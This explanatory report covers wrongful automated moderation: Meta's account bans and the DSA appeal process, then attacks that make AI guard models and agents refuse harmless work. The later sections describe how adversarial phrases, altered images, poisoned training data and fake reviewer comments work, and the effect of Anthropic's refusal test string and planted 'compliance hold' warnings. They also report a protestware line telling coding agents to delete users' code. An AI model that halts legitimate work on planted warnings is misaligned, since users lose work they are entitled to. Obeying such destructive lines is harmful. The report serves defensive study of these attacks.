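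How soon a reviewer needs to look at a flagged account depends on what the user would lose by waiting. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes and its administrators were locked out for several hours, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. A hobby photographer might not have noticed the interruption, but the coalition couldn't reach its Instagram followers for hours on the day it most needed to.

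Meta has shown that it can set a deadline for reviewing restrictions. In a filing to Brazil's electoral court that month, it listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The court had ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, under threat of a daily fine of about $98,000, after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions. Newsrooms and smaller campaigns would benefit from the same deadline, but Meta would have to verify who qualified, or scammers would claim the faster service too.

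Penalties that increase step by step allow time to discover mistakes. Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* describes Discord's attempt to rehabilitate people who break its rules rather than ban them permanently, as most platforms do. When a platform overturns a strike, it should also correct any later penalty that counted it. For example, if YouTube overturns the first of a user's two strikes, it should shorten the two-week upload ban to one week. If it closed a channel over three strikes, it should restore the channel as soon as it overturns any one of them.

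It would also be fairer to count everything a detector finds in one evening as one incident. An intruder who plants twenty pictures in an hour would then cause one strike instead of twenty. Dishonest users could exploit this by posting all their banned material at once, so reviewers should still be able to treat a large batch as more serious.

Gradual penalties don't protect someone accused of the most serious violations, since one confirmed image can get an account banned. That person depends almost entirely on the review before the ban and the appeal after it.

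### Meta's automated bans and appeals

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had marked their accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises the New York Times investigation that reported the case and describes the refusal as automated.

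Athenia Rodney had run JuneteenthNY, a community group, for 17 years when hackers seized her accounts and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again within days over copyright, and then reinstated it.

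More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for clearer explanations of bans and human review of appeals. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) that the group behind the petition, People Over Platforms, also offers account recovery services. The group therefore has an interest in the matter, though the signatories' complaints may still be true.

It is disputed whether people or AI decide these appeals. Constantin writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) contradicts the claim about appeals, since it lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that stay with people. They could both be partly right if software rejects some appeals before they reach a final decision, or if a person approves the software's recommendation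 with little review. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many account appeals a person examined and how long each took.

In its defence, Meta says its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases are poor evidence against the new tools, but they still show that Meta's appeals failed to correct serious mistakes. The 13% is an average, so the new tools could do better or worse than that on account bans, where mistakes do the most damage.

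Even a model that makes fewer mistakes than people can be bad at reviewing its own decisions. If a model wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal, human reviewers who miss one wrongful ban in ten would leave 100 people banned. If the appeals instead go back to the same model with the same evidence, and it repeats 80% of its mistakes, 800 people would stay banned. A different model would probably do better, as would the same model if users could submit new evidence.

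Some evidence suggests that wrongful bans are becoming more common. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. The group can count only the cases it hears about, so the increase may reflect more people learning where to report them. Some of the takedowns may also have been correct.

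Meta's staff cuts have made mistakes harder to fix. According to Harrison Dupré, an employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at the company find it "very difficult" to reach a person who can help.

### What the law requires of an appeal

European users have more rights than most. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to give reasons when it removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how the user can object. Where relevant, it must also say whether it acted on a notice or on its own checks.

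Knowing whether a notice or the platform's own detector led to a removal can help someone who suspects an attack. If it was a notice, the gym's customer can look for a false claimant. If the detector flagged his video, he should look at the file or at who had access to his account. The platform has to name the person who sent a notice only where strictly necessary, which protects honest complainants.

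The reason a platform gives for a suspension helps with an appeal only if it is correct. An administrator who appealed the No Kings suspension on the first day would have answered the wrong accusation. Meta first attributed the suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, but a day later its spokesman said security systems had detected a tool using Claude, an AI model, to read profiles and posts.

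Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint shows that the content broke no law or rule, or that the user's conduct didn't justify the penalty, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

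The limit applies to the decision on the complaint, so the original post removal or account ban may still be automatic. The article leaves some doubt about what counts as supervision. A person who studies each case clearly meets the requirement, but someone who approves 300 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each, which would be hard to call a real review.

Article 12 also requires platforms to offer users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* sets out. A banned user in the EU can cite this rule if a platform offers only a chatbot.

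If the internal complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the case to a certified outside body. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine of these bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that they must be independent and charge users little or nothing. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, the dispute body that has complained that platforms send it too little content. Platforms must take part in good faith, but the bodies can't force them to accept the result.

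The Hansons work from Portugal, so these rights should have covered them. Meta replied that she could not request another review, which may have been true of its own process. But the DSA also requires a platform that rejects a complaint to tell the user about outside dispute bodies, and a user who is told only that no further review is available may give up.

Users anywhere can ask the Oversight Board to review a Meta decision once they have exhausted the company's appeals. The Board accepts very few cases, so it is a poor way to get one account back quickly. It can do more about errors that affect many people, as it did when it found that the Colombian cartoon had been wrongly listed.

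### What reversal rates measure

Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that 30% of internal appeals in the EU succeeded, reversing nearly 50 million decisions. The success rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong overall, because people choose whether to appeal.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 removals, 1,000 are mistakes. If 60% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 10% of the real offenders do, the platform receives 600 justified appeals and 900 unjustified ones. If it grants three-quarters of the justified appeals and rejects all the unjustified ones, it reverses 450 of 1,500 decisions, or 30%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The reversal rate would also be 30% if 3,000 of the removals were mistakes, everyone was equally likely to appeal and the platform judged every appeal correctly.

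A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because a platform could halve its rate either by making half as many mistakes or by refusing half of the appeals it should grant. Regulators would learn more if experts outside the original team judged a random sample of decisions again, including ones that nobody appealed.

The rates at which outside bodies overturn platform decisions are even harder to interpret. These bodies handled only a little over 1,800 cases in the period that Pingen covers, and people who take a dispute to one probably have stronger cases than average. In an earlier period, Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than three-quarters of the 1,500 platform decisions it ruled on, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. But some of those users won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content.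 If half the cases ended that way and platforms were wrong in half of the others, the overturn rate would be 75%.

A default win shows that the platform didn't defend its decision, but it may do little for a suspended user because the platform can decline to follow the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe received its founding grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, but its high rate of rulings against platforms shows no obvious sign of favouritism.

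### What to do after a wrongful penalty

A user may get only one appeal, so it is worth spending an hour on the evidence first, unless the appeal is due sooner. Following the order below also reduces the risk of losing evidence if the user loses the account.

1. Save the notice. Take a screenshot that shows the rule, the date, the time, any reference number and the deadline for an appeal. Copy the address of the post and of the account.
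2. If the accusation concerns child abuse imagery, don't download, copy or forward the material, even to prove innocence, because possessing it is a serious crime. Write down when and where it appeared, and speak to a lawyer before sending a detailed statement to anyone.
3. Look for signs of a takeover, such as an unfamiliar login or a newly linked account. From a trusted device, record what is there, then secure the email account first, change the passwords and end all other sessions. Ask the bank to block any advertising charges.
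4. Download the account's data while it is still available, especially the login history. Pilz's record of a session in Cameroon came from such a download. People in the EU can also request their data under privacy law after losing access.
5. Collect proof of what really happened. This could be the original file with its creation date, a licence, or messages from someone who threatened to have the account removed. Keep ransom demands complete, with the sender's address, and don't pay.
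6. Send one clear appeal through the official form. Name the rule, explain in a few sentences why the post didn't break it, and attach the best evidence. Someone whose account was hijacked should say so at the start and give the time of the intruder's login. A copyright removal may need a counter-notice instead, which has legal consequences of its own.
7. Ask for a person to review the case, and in the EU mention Article 20. Keep every reply, including automatic ones, because an outside body will want to see what the platform decided.
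8. Tell customers or followers through another channel where to find reliable news. Opening a replacement account is risky, since the platform may treat it as an attempt to evade the ban. Strangers who offer to recover an account in exchange for a password or a login code are probably trying to steal it.
9. If the platform refuses, go to an outside body promptly. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but only if the removal or suspension happened in the last six months. Others can try the Oversight Board for Meta's services, a consumer regulator or a journalist. A lawyer makes sense when the losses are large or the police are involved.
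10. After getting the account back, check that the strike has gone too and that linked pages and advertising tools work. Keep the whole file, since the influencer whom Meta restored lost the account again within days.

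## Making AI guard models block innocent requests

A chatbot or image generator produces its output while the user waits, so no human can moderate it at that moment. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that AI companies therefore rely heavily on automatic checks, and that researchers have studied over-moderation by these systems comparatively little. Many of these checks are guard models.

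### Where guard models sit and what they read

A service can put a guard before the main model to check requests, after it to check answers, or in both places. The guard typically returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a category such as violent crime. When a guard before the main model returns "unsafe", the user gets a fixed refusal and the main model never receives the request, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. A guard after the main model lets the model write its answer, then discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe".

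Some AI agents have a guard that checks each action before the agent takes it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that if the guard can't finish a check in time, the operator has to either let unchecked actions through or stop legitimate work.

The user controls only part of what a guard reads or learns from.

| Material | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|
| The prompt template, which is standing text that an app adds to every request | The app's developer, or anyone who can change the template |
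| Pictures and documents that the user attaches | Whoever made them, or altered them before the user found them |
| Examples that the developer trains the guard on | People whose past requests end up among the examples |
| Comments from human reviewers | A dishonest reviewer, or someone who has taken over a reviewer's account |

Guard models therefore share the main weakness of platform moderation, which is that outsiders supply some of the material being judged and the service acts on the result immediately. One refusal does much less harm than a ban because the user can usually rephrase the request, but rephrasing won't help if the guard is reacting to something in the prompt template or the picture.

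### A short phrase that blocks almost every request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, seem to have been the first to describe false positives as a way to attack guard models. (They posted an earlier version in 2024.) They consider four kinds of attacker:

- Someone who has a copy of the guard and can slip a phrase into the victim's prompt template. The copy lets them calculate which wording will work.
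- Someone who can change the template but has no copy, and has to find a phrase by trial and error.
- Someone who can add bad examples to the data that a developer uses for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further.
- Someone who can do both, and teaches the model to refuse requests that contain a particular phrase.

The attacker's goal can be written as a formula. Let *u* be a user's harmless request, *t* the template and *f* the guard, which returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". The attacker replaces the template with *t*′, the guard with *f*′, or both, so that for every harmless request

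*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 but *f*′(*u* + *t*′) = 1

where the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The first two attackers change only the template, the third changes only the model, and the fourth changes both. Blocking every request is the ideal, so the experiments measure what share of harmless requests the guard blocks.

To find a phrase, the software starts with an openly harmful request, then repeatedly replaces and deletes parts of it while keeping the guard's verdict at "unsafe". It ends up with a few words that mean little to a human reader.

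Phrases of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's guard models, block over 97% of harmless requests, which ranged from general questions to maths and programming. Phrases that avoided a list of toxic words were longer, at about 49 characters, but no less effective, and a filter for offensive language would miss them.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. With toxic words banned from the attack phrase and the phrase inserted at a random point in the request, the success rate was 39% on the first version, 65% on the second and 82% on the third. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that the developers paid too little attention to false positives. The trend fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since other things also changed between versions.

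Attackers without a copy of the model did worse. Phrases found by trial and error still got about 85% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3 when the phrase came at the end, but only 53% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Phrases made for Llama Guard 3 worked 66% of the time on Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, and less than 1% of the time on GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suspect that the attacks worked less often on GPT-4o because it reasons better, though they did not test this. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to guards in use today.

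The attacker also has to get the phrase into the template, either by exploiting a security flaw in the user's app or by publishing a useful-looking template that already contains it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao built a maths tool with AnythingLLM, an app with 46 vulnerabilities listed in a public database. Almost all requests failed once the tool's template contained the phrase. Someone who can rewrite files on a victim's computer could do much worse damage, so the attack is attractive mainly because it is stealthy. The user sees only refusals that look like the service's fault.

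### Ordinary pictures that a guard rejects

Pictures are easier to plant than template phrases, because people constantly download and reuse them. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), Shao, Liu and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that AI models refused harmless questions about them. They imagined an AI company publishing such pictures online to make a rival's model look bad. Their attack exploited the main model's tendency to refuse, and Shi and colleagues later used the idea to attack separate guard models.

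The attacker can't know what a user will ask about the picture, so Shao and colleagues tuned each picture on a set of sample questions. When Shi and colleagues tried that method on Llama Guard 3 Vision, which reads both text and images, it succeeded about 97% of the time with the sample questions but only 69% with realistic new ones.

A guard converts each picture into a long list of numbers that represents its content. An attacker can also adjust a harmless picture until its numbers resemble those of an unsafe one. But any single unsafe picture has its own colours, lighting and background, and the attacker may end up copying those.

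Suppose the guard scored pictures only on violence, redness and darkness. A harmless picture scores (0, 4, 4), and three violent ones score (9, 8, 1), (9, 1, 8) and (9, 3, 3). To match the first violent picture, an attacker has to make the harmless one redder and lighter as well as raise its violence score, which uses up part of the very small change allowed. The average of the three violent pictures is (9, 4, 4), so an attacker who aims for that average only has to raise the violence score.

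Shi and colleagues refine this idea by aiming at a collection of unsafe pictures, giving more weight to those that the altered picture already resembles. They also use sample questions to check that the guard's verdict changes. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe picture to aim at, 82% with 50, and 85% with 100.

The headline success rate of 78 to 84% with unknown questions is for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Across all four guards, two sets of pictures and two strengths of alteration, the rates ranged from 70 to 86%. The guards rejected almost none of the unaltered pictures, but before the attack Shi and colleagues had removed pictures and questions that caused false alarms. The near-zero rejection rate therefore isolates the attack's effect and doesn't measure how often guards ordinarily make mistakes.

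An attacker can also choose which violation the guard model reports. By aiming only at unsafe pictures of one kind, Shi and colleagues got harmless pictures labelled as violence or sexual content in 77 to 81% of attempts. This would matter most on a service that suspends users for serious violations. A user who uploaded one of these pictures, such as someone else's holiday photo, could have their account suspended as well as their request blocked.

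These results assume that the attacker has a full copy of the guard. That is realistic for the four guards in the study, which anyone can download, but not for a guard that a company keeps private. Pictures made for one guard fooled the other three less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as useful to an attacker who runs a competing service, because that service's guard would still accept the pictures.

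Defenders can use the same fact by refusing a request only when a second, private guard also flags it, much as a platform can check a match with a second, secret hash. But if each guard catches 90% of violations and their mistakes are independent, this system will block only 81% of violations.

### What the tested defences cost

A defence against false positives is useful only if the guard still catches real violations. Of the two studies of guard models, only the one by Zhang, Xiong and Mao measured whether it does.

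| Defence | Who tested it | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text, or a protective phrase that the defender adds | Zhang, Xiong and Mao | Success fell to around 40% | The guard caught fewer than 30% of real violations and wrongly blocked over 10% of normal harmless requests |
| Compressing the picture | Shi and colleagues | Success fell from 78% to 71% | Not measured |
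| Blurring the picture | Shi and colleagues | Success fell from 78% to 67% | Not measured |
| Smoothing the picture | Shi and colleagues | Success fell from 78% to 61% | Not measured |
| Adding random noise to the picture | Shao and colleagues | Fewer refusals | The main model's accuracy fell from 92% to about 80% |
| Cleaning the picture with an image-generating model | Shao and colleagues | Fewer refusals | Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, and answers took up to 13% longer |
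| Training the main model on altered pictures | Shao and colleagues | Refusals fell to around 60% | Lower accuracy and a lot of computing |

When nobody is attacking the guard, the text defences are worse than doing nothing. If 10 of 1,000 requests are violations, a guard with these defences would miss at least seven violations and wrongly block about 100 of the 990 harmless requests.

Blurring or smoothing removes fine detail, which weakens the planted signal but may also make the guard miss real weapons. The increase in missed violations could be small or large, so a service should test either measure on real violations before adopting it.

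Some protections don't require changing the guard. An app can compare its prompt template with a trusted copy before using it, which would expose an inserted phrase. A service can also tell the user whether the text or the picture caused the refusal, so that someone with an altered picture could replace it instead of repeatedly rewriting the question. That information also slightly helps people trying to get banned material through, so a service might withhold it for the most dangerous categories.

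### Poisoning the training examples

Zhang, Xiong and Mao also fine-tuned OpenAI's chat models on harmless requests paired with refusals. Ten such examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless requests. With 20 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse only when a trigger phrase was present, it refused 78% of the requests that contained the phrase. The trigger was an ordinary, polite instruction, unlikely to raise suspicion. To reach the higher rate, an attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the victim's template. GPT-4o was much harder to corrupt, refusing 2% of requests without a trigger and about 13% with one.

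These attackers need access to the developer's training data, which they might get as insiders or by publishing a dataset that the developer downloads. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rapid Poison* how an outsider could poison a guard without such access. They study Rapid Response, a method Anthropic uses in some of its safeguards. When someone finds a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to produce banned material), an AI model writes variations of it, and the developer trains the guard on them.

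The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the variations. That model then writes harmless text of the attacker's choice instead of variations, and the text enters the training data labelled as an attack. The guard learns to treat the subject, format or name in that text as a sign of danger.

Huang and colleagues needed only 18 poisoned jailbreaks to make up about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. They tested the result on Llama Guard 4:

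| Target | Harmless requests blocked | Effect on other harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | Up to about 29% in other formats |
| Professional law | 98% | An average of about 5% on other subjects, across five such attacks |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% for requests that mention Claude or Gemini |

The same method could make a guard block questions about a competitor's products. A narrow target makes the attack harder to notice, because the guard's overall error rate barely changes. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on an experimental copy of the process, so the tests don't show that anyone has poisoned a guard in use.

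A developer could have an independent model or person check that each example labelled as a jailbreak really is one. This should catch a law exam question mislabelled as a jailbreak. A fixed "golden" set of examples, like the ones spam filter developers use, would also help if it included harmless requests on many subjects and in many formats.

### Language models as platform moderators

Some platforms also use general-purpose language models to judge posts. An attacker might be able to plant text that makes such a model flag someone else's post, but the text would first have to reach the model. It could be in a reply that the model is given for context, the written part of a user's report, or a reviewer's comment.

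The best evidence concerns fabricated reviewers' comments, which Lu and colleagues showed to language models. Even a comment that contradicted the model with almost no explanation cut Gemini 2.5's accuracy on harmless posts in one dataset from 80% to 47%. In tests of two smaller models on the same dataset, false comments of various kinds reversed 57% of correct verdicts on harmless posts, compared with 21% on hateful ones. Asking a model neutrally to reconsider did not undo the damage.

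But a comment that the prompt presents as a reviewer's judgement carries more authority than a stranger's reply under a post. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, tests text that ordinary users might write, but only text meant to get their own violations past the moderator. One model, DeepSeek-v3.1, resisted direct instructions but was vulnerable when the text assigned it a persona. A third party's reply or report could plausibly make a model flag an innocent post, given how easily false reviewer comments swayed the models, but there seems to be no published test of this.

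A platform can avoid much of the risk by having the model judge the post before it reads any complaint. If the model's verdict changes after it reads the complaint, a person can decide whether the complaint contained new evidence or only pressure.

Lu and colleagues tried two ways to protect the models. In one, they placed a truthful reviewer's comment before the false one. In the other, they asked a model that had followed the false comment to judge the post again without relying on that comment. The table shows how often two models were right on one of the datasets.

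| Situation | Qwen3-8B, hateful posts | Qwen3-8B, harmless posts | Gemma4-E4B, hateful posts | Gemma4-E4B, harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comment | 85% | 67% | 65% | 91% |
| After the false comment | 38% | 6% | 64% | 30% |
| With a truthful comment first | Over 99% | 8% | 99% | 24% |
| After a request to judge afresh | 42% | 47% | 65% | 34% |

The truthful comment raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy from 22% to 54%, but it did so by making the model label nearly every post hateful, including 92% of the harmless ones. The request to judge afresh helped Qwen3-8B with harmless posts but did little for Gemma4-E4B. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the truthful comment, which would leave false accusations almost unchanged with Qwen3-8B and increase them with Gemma4-E4B.

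### Why guards drift towards over-blocking

A developer who counts only missed violations can get a perfect score by blocking everything. Nobody would release such a guard, but as with the removal deadlines, the worse a miss is compared with a wrongful block, the less evidence the guard needs to justify blocking. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the guard should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. A low threshold makes an attacker's job easier. If the guard assigns a harmless request a 0.1% chance of being a violation, the attacker has to raise those odds by a factor of about 10 to get it blocked, compared with about 1,000 if the threshold were 50%.

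Training can cause the same drift. If most of the attacks in the training data look alike, the guard can learn their appearance instead of their purpose. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. In the training data, the attack often came near the end of the text. One defended version of Llama 3 refused 6% of harmless exam questions when they came first in a prompt and 90% when they came second. Without the defence, it refused 4% of the second questions.

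Single words can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that adding one word that is common in attacks increased false refusals by up to 50%, while other technical words of similar length did not. *InjecGuard* (2024) had already shown that one everyday word could make two advanced guards classify a harmless sentence as malicious. An attacker who knows which words trigger a guard can exploit them without any mathematics.

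Guards vary a lot in how they balance catching harmful requests against allowing harmless ones. Figures from Zhang, Guan and colleagues imply that WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked all 100 harmful requests in their test, but also 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they looked harmful. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 81 of the harmful requests, but just one of the ordinary harmless ones and 10 of those that looked harmful. When the researchers sent the requests as pictures of text, neither guard blocked anything. Altered pictures can't fool a guard that can't read pictures, but such a guard also misses every violation sent as a picture.

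Developers have good reasons to accept some over-blocking. Helping someone build a weapon could do irreversible harm, whereas most people who are wrongly refused lose a minute. Users see answers immediately, so a reviewer can't catch a missed violation first. A jailbreak that works once can also spread to thousands of people, which makes each miss more harmful than it first appears.

These reasons are strongest for the most serious dangers and weak for a guard that screens homework questions or photo edits. They also depend on wrongful refusals being scattered, so that each user meets one only occasionally and can work around it. An attack concentrates refusals on one person, company or subject, so a low average error rate doesn't help a law student whose every question is refused.

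False alarms can also cause missed violations. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer whose guard blocks too many harmless requests may have to raise the guard's threshold for blocking, which lets more jailbreaks through. Shi and colleagues expect some frustrated users to turn off their safety checks. So even a developer who cares only about missed violations has a reason to test how easily someone can make the guard block harmless requests.

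## Stopping AI agents with planted warnings

An attacker can stop an AI agent without fooling a separate guard model. Agents read web pages, files and messages that outsiders wrote, and this text can cause an induced refusal, in which the agent or its provider's safety filter stops legitimate work.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare the contracts of five local gyms. One gym's owner has added a line to his website claiming that a court order forbids anyone to process the page. An agent that treats this claim as true may skip the page, or abandon the whole comparison and report a legal problem. The owner doesn't need to know who the customer is or have access to the customer's computer.

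*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) had already described a similar attack on simpler systems that look up documents in a database before answering a question. The attacker adds a single "blocker" document, designed so that the system retrieves it for one particular question and then declines to answer. The refusal seems to have an innocent cause, such as missing information or a safety concern. Attacking an agent this way may stop a whole task instead of a single answer.

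### Anthropic's refusal test string

Anthropic's safety filters can cut off its model Claude in the middle of an answer. At first they did so without a message explaining why, and app developers had to make sure their software could handle these interruptions. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore gave them a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that triggered a refusal. Developers could send it to Claude and see how their app responded, without writing a harmful request.

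The string also worked when it came from someone else. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats among the places where an outsider could leave it. A January 2026 post on hackers.pub reported that Claude apparently stopped when simply given a link to Anthropic's own documentation page and asked about it.

One copy of the string could block every later request in a conversation. Claude doesn't retain messages between requests, so an app typically resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose an agent is working through 40 support tickets in one conversation, and the twelfth contains the string. The agent stops there, and retrying fails, as do the other 28 tickets, because every later request still includes the twelfth. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused message before continuing,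 but software that didn't do this stayed stuck until a person intervened. An agent that opened a new conversation for each ticket would have lost only the twelfth.

### The agent on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles. Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account then admitted that it was an agent built on Claude. Wikipedia forbids using AI to write articles from scratch, so an editor used the test string against it. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

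*The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog, reports that somebody had put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page. The logs showed usage policy violations but no errors, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Dropping the Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because the stored conversation already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The agent's operator then cleared the history and changed the software to replace the string before Claude could read it.

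An AI agent wrote that account, so details such as the twelve hours are uncertain. But The Wikipedian independently supports the main points. The string worked the first time, and an editor's second attempt about a week later failed. An editor who searched the agent's public code found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

The Wikipedia editors were enforcing a rule against an account that was breaking it, so it would be unfair to treat them like someone who sabotages a competitor. Still, the same method could have stopped an agent that was allowed to be there. Anyone can edit a talk page, and ending an agent's session there may also stop unrelated work.

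### The fix, and refusals that look like success

Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026, so the string no longer caused a refusal. On 13 May, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer mentioned the string. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained publicly what it changed.

Disabling one string doesn't stop safety filters from reacting to other text. The security company ESET found that hackers had put text in malware to make AI scanners refuse to finish inspecting it. ESET advises companies to check further when a scanner gives no answer.

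Missing answers are easy to overlook. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment that stops before running any checks but leaves a record that looks like a normal completion. Olejnik recommends marking such a case "assessment incomplete" and trying another method.

By November 2026, Anthropic was warning developers that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss them. Refusals now come with a category, such as cyber harm, and most apps can have a different Claude model retry the request automatically. A category would have shortened the search in the Wikipedia case, but it wouldn't have identified the page that contained the string, so the software that fetches pages has to keep a record of that.

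### Why site owners set these traps

Many people who used the string wanted to keep AI away from their own work. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of spam from language models, put the string on every page of the blog. When a user then asked Claude about one of those pages, Claude said its safety filters had flagged the chat. Another site owner, cerement.codeberg.page (2026), posted the string in February and noted no sign of a useful equivalent for other companies' agents.

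In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, added a line to its output that told coding agents to delete their users' tests and code. He considers generative AI unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance", according to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026). The line was erased from a person's screen but software could still read it. The release notes did, however, discourage using the new version with coding agents. The line told agents to act rather than inducing them to refuse, but text that induces refusals reaches them by the same route. Error messages, package descriptions and comments in code can also carry planted text.

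Large companies more often block agents openly. According to a report by The Verge, which Owen (2026) summarises in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data, Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Parvez (2026) writes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that some sites also block agents after mistaking them for scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk.

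Openly blocking AI agents is fairer to users than planting a warning. An agent that can't open one page can tell the user and carry on with the others, whereas a planted warning may end the whole conversation. The warning doesn't save the site bandwidth, since the agent has to load the page before it can react, and it doesn't stop scrapers that collect pages without having a model read them. The best argument for planted warnings is that they can stop agents that pass for ordinary visitors, which a site may not be able to block.

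Programmers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about whether software projects may set such traps. One thought that people deserve what they get if they use AI on a project that asks them not to. Others objected that someone might want AI only to explain the code, and that sabotaging people who make their own copy goes against the spirit of open source.

### How well false warnings work

A false warning has to convince the agent, unlike the test string, which triggered a filter regardless of what the surrounding text meant. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) measured how often false warnings convince agents in simulated office work, such as reviewing reports and publishing documents.

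The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. Xiao started with 63 of its task pairs and kept the 51 in which the agent would read text planted by an outsider. He gave each agent the ordinary version of a task, which it should complete, and a version in which a document or notes field contained a fabricated "urgent compliance hold", an order not to publish, send or execute anything. The official records, such as a report's approval status, stayed the same, so the agent should still have completed the task.

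Each model did the tasks once with its original instructions and once with an added instruction to be cautious. In the table, a wrongful stop means that the agent completed the ordinary version of a task but failed the version with the warning.

| Model | Wrongful stops, original instructions | Wrongful stops, cautious instructions | Ordinary tasks completed, original | Ordinary tasks completed, cautious |
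|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest to stop with its original instructions and the easiest with the cautious ones. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have seen no drawback to the cautious instructions, because the model completed 96% of those tasks with either set.

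The figures for GPT-5.4 are harder to interpret. Under the cautious instructions, it failed 29% of the ordinary tasks, which had no planted warning. If those failures were random, about 21% of the pairs (0.71 × 0.29) would count as wrongful stops even if the warning had no effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives about 4%, so nearly all of its 86.3% wrongful-stop rate must come from the warning.

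On the other hand, a model that fails an ordinary task can't add to the count of wrongful stops. Among the tasks GPT-5.4 could complete without a warning, it failed the version with a warning about 31% of the time under the original instructions and 58% under the cautious ones, a larger increase than the table shows.

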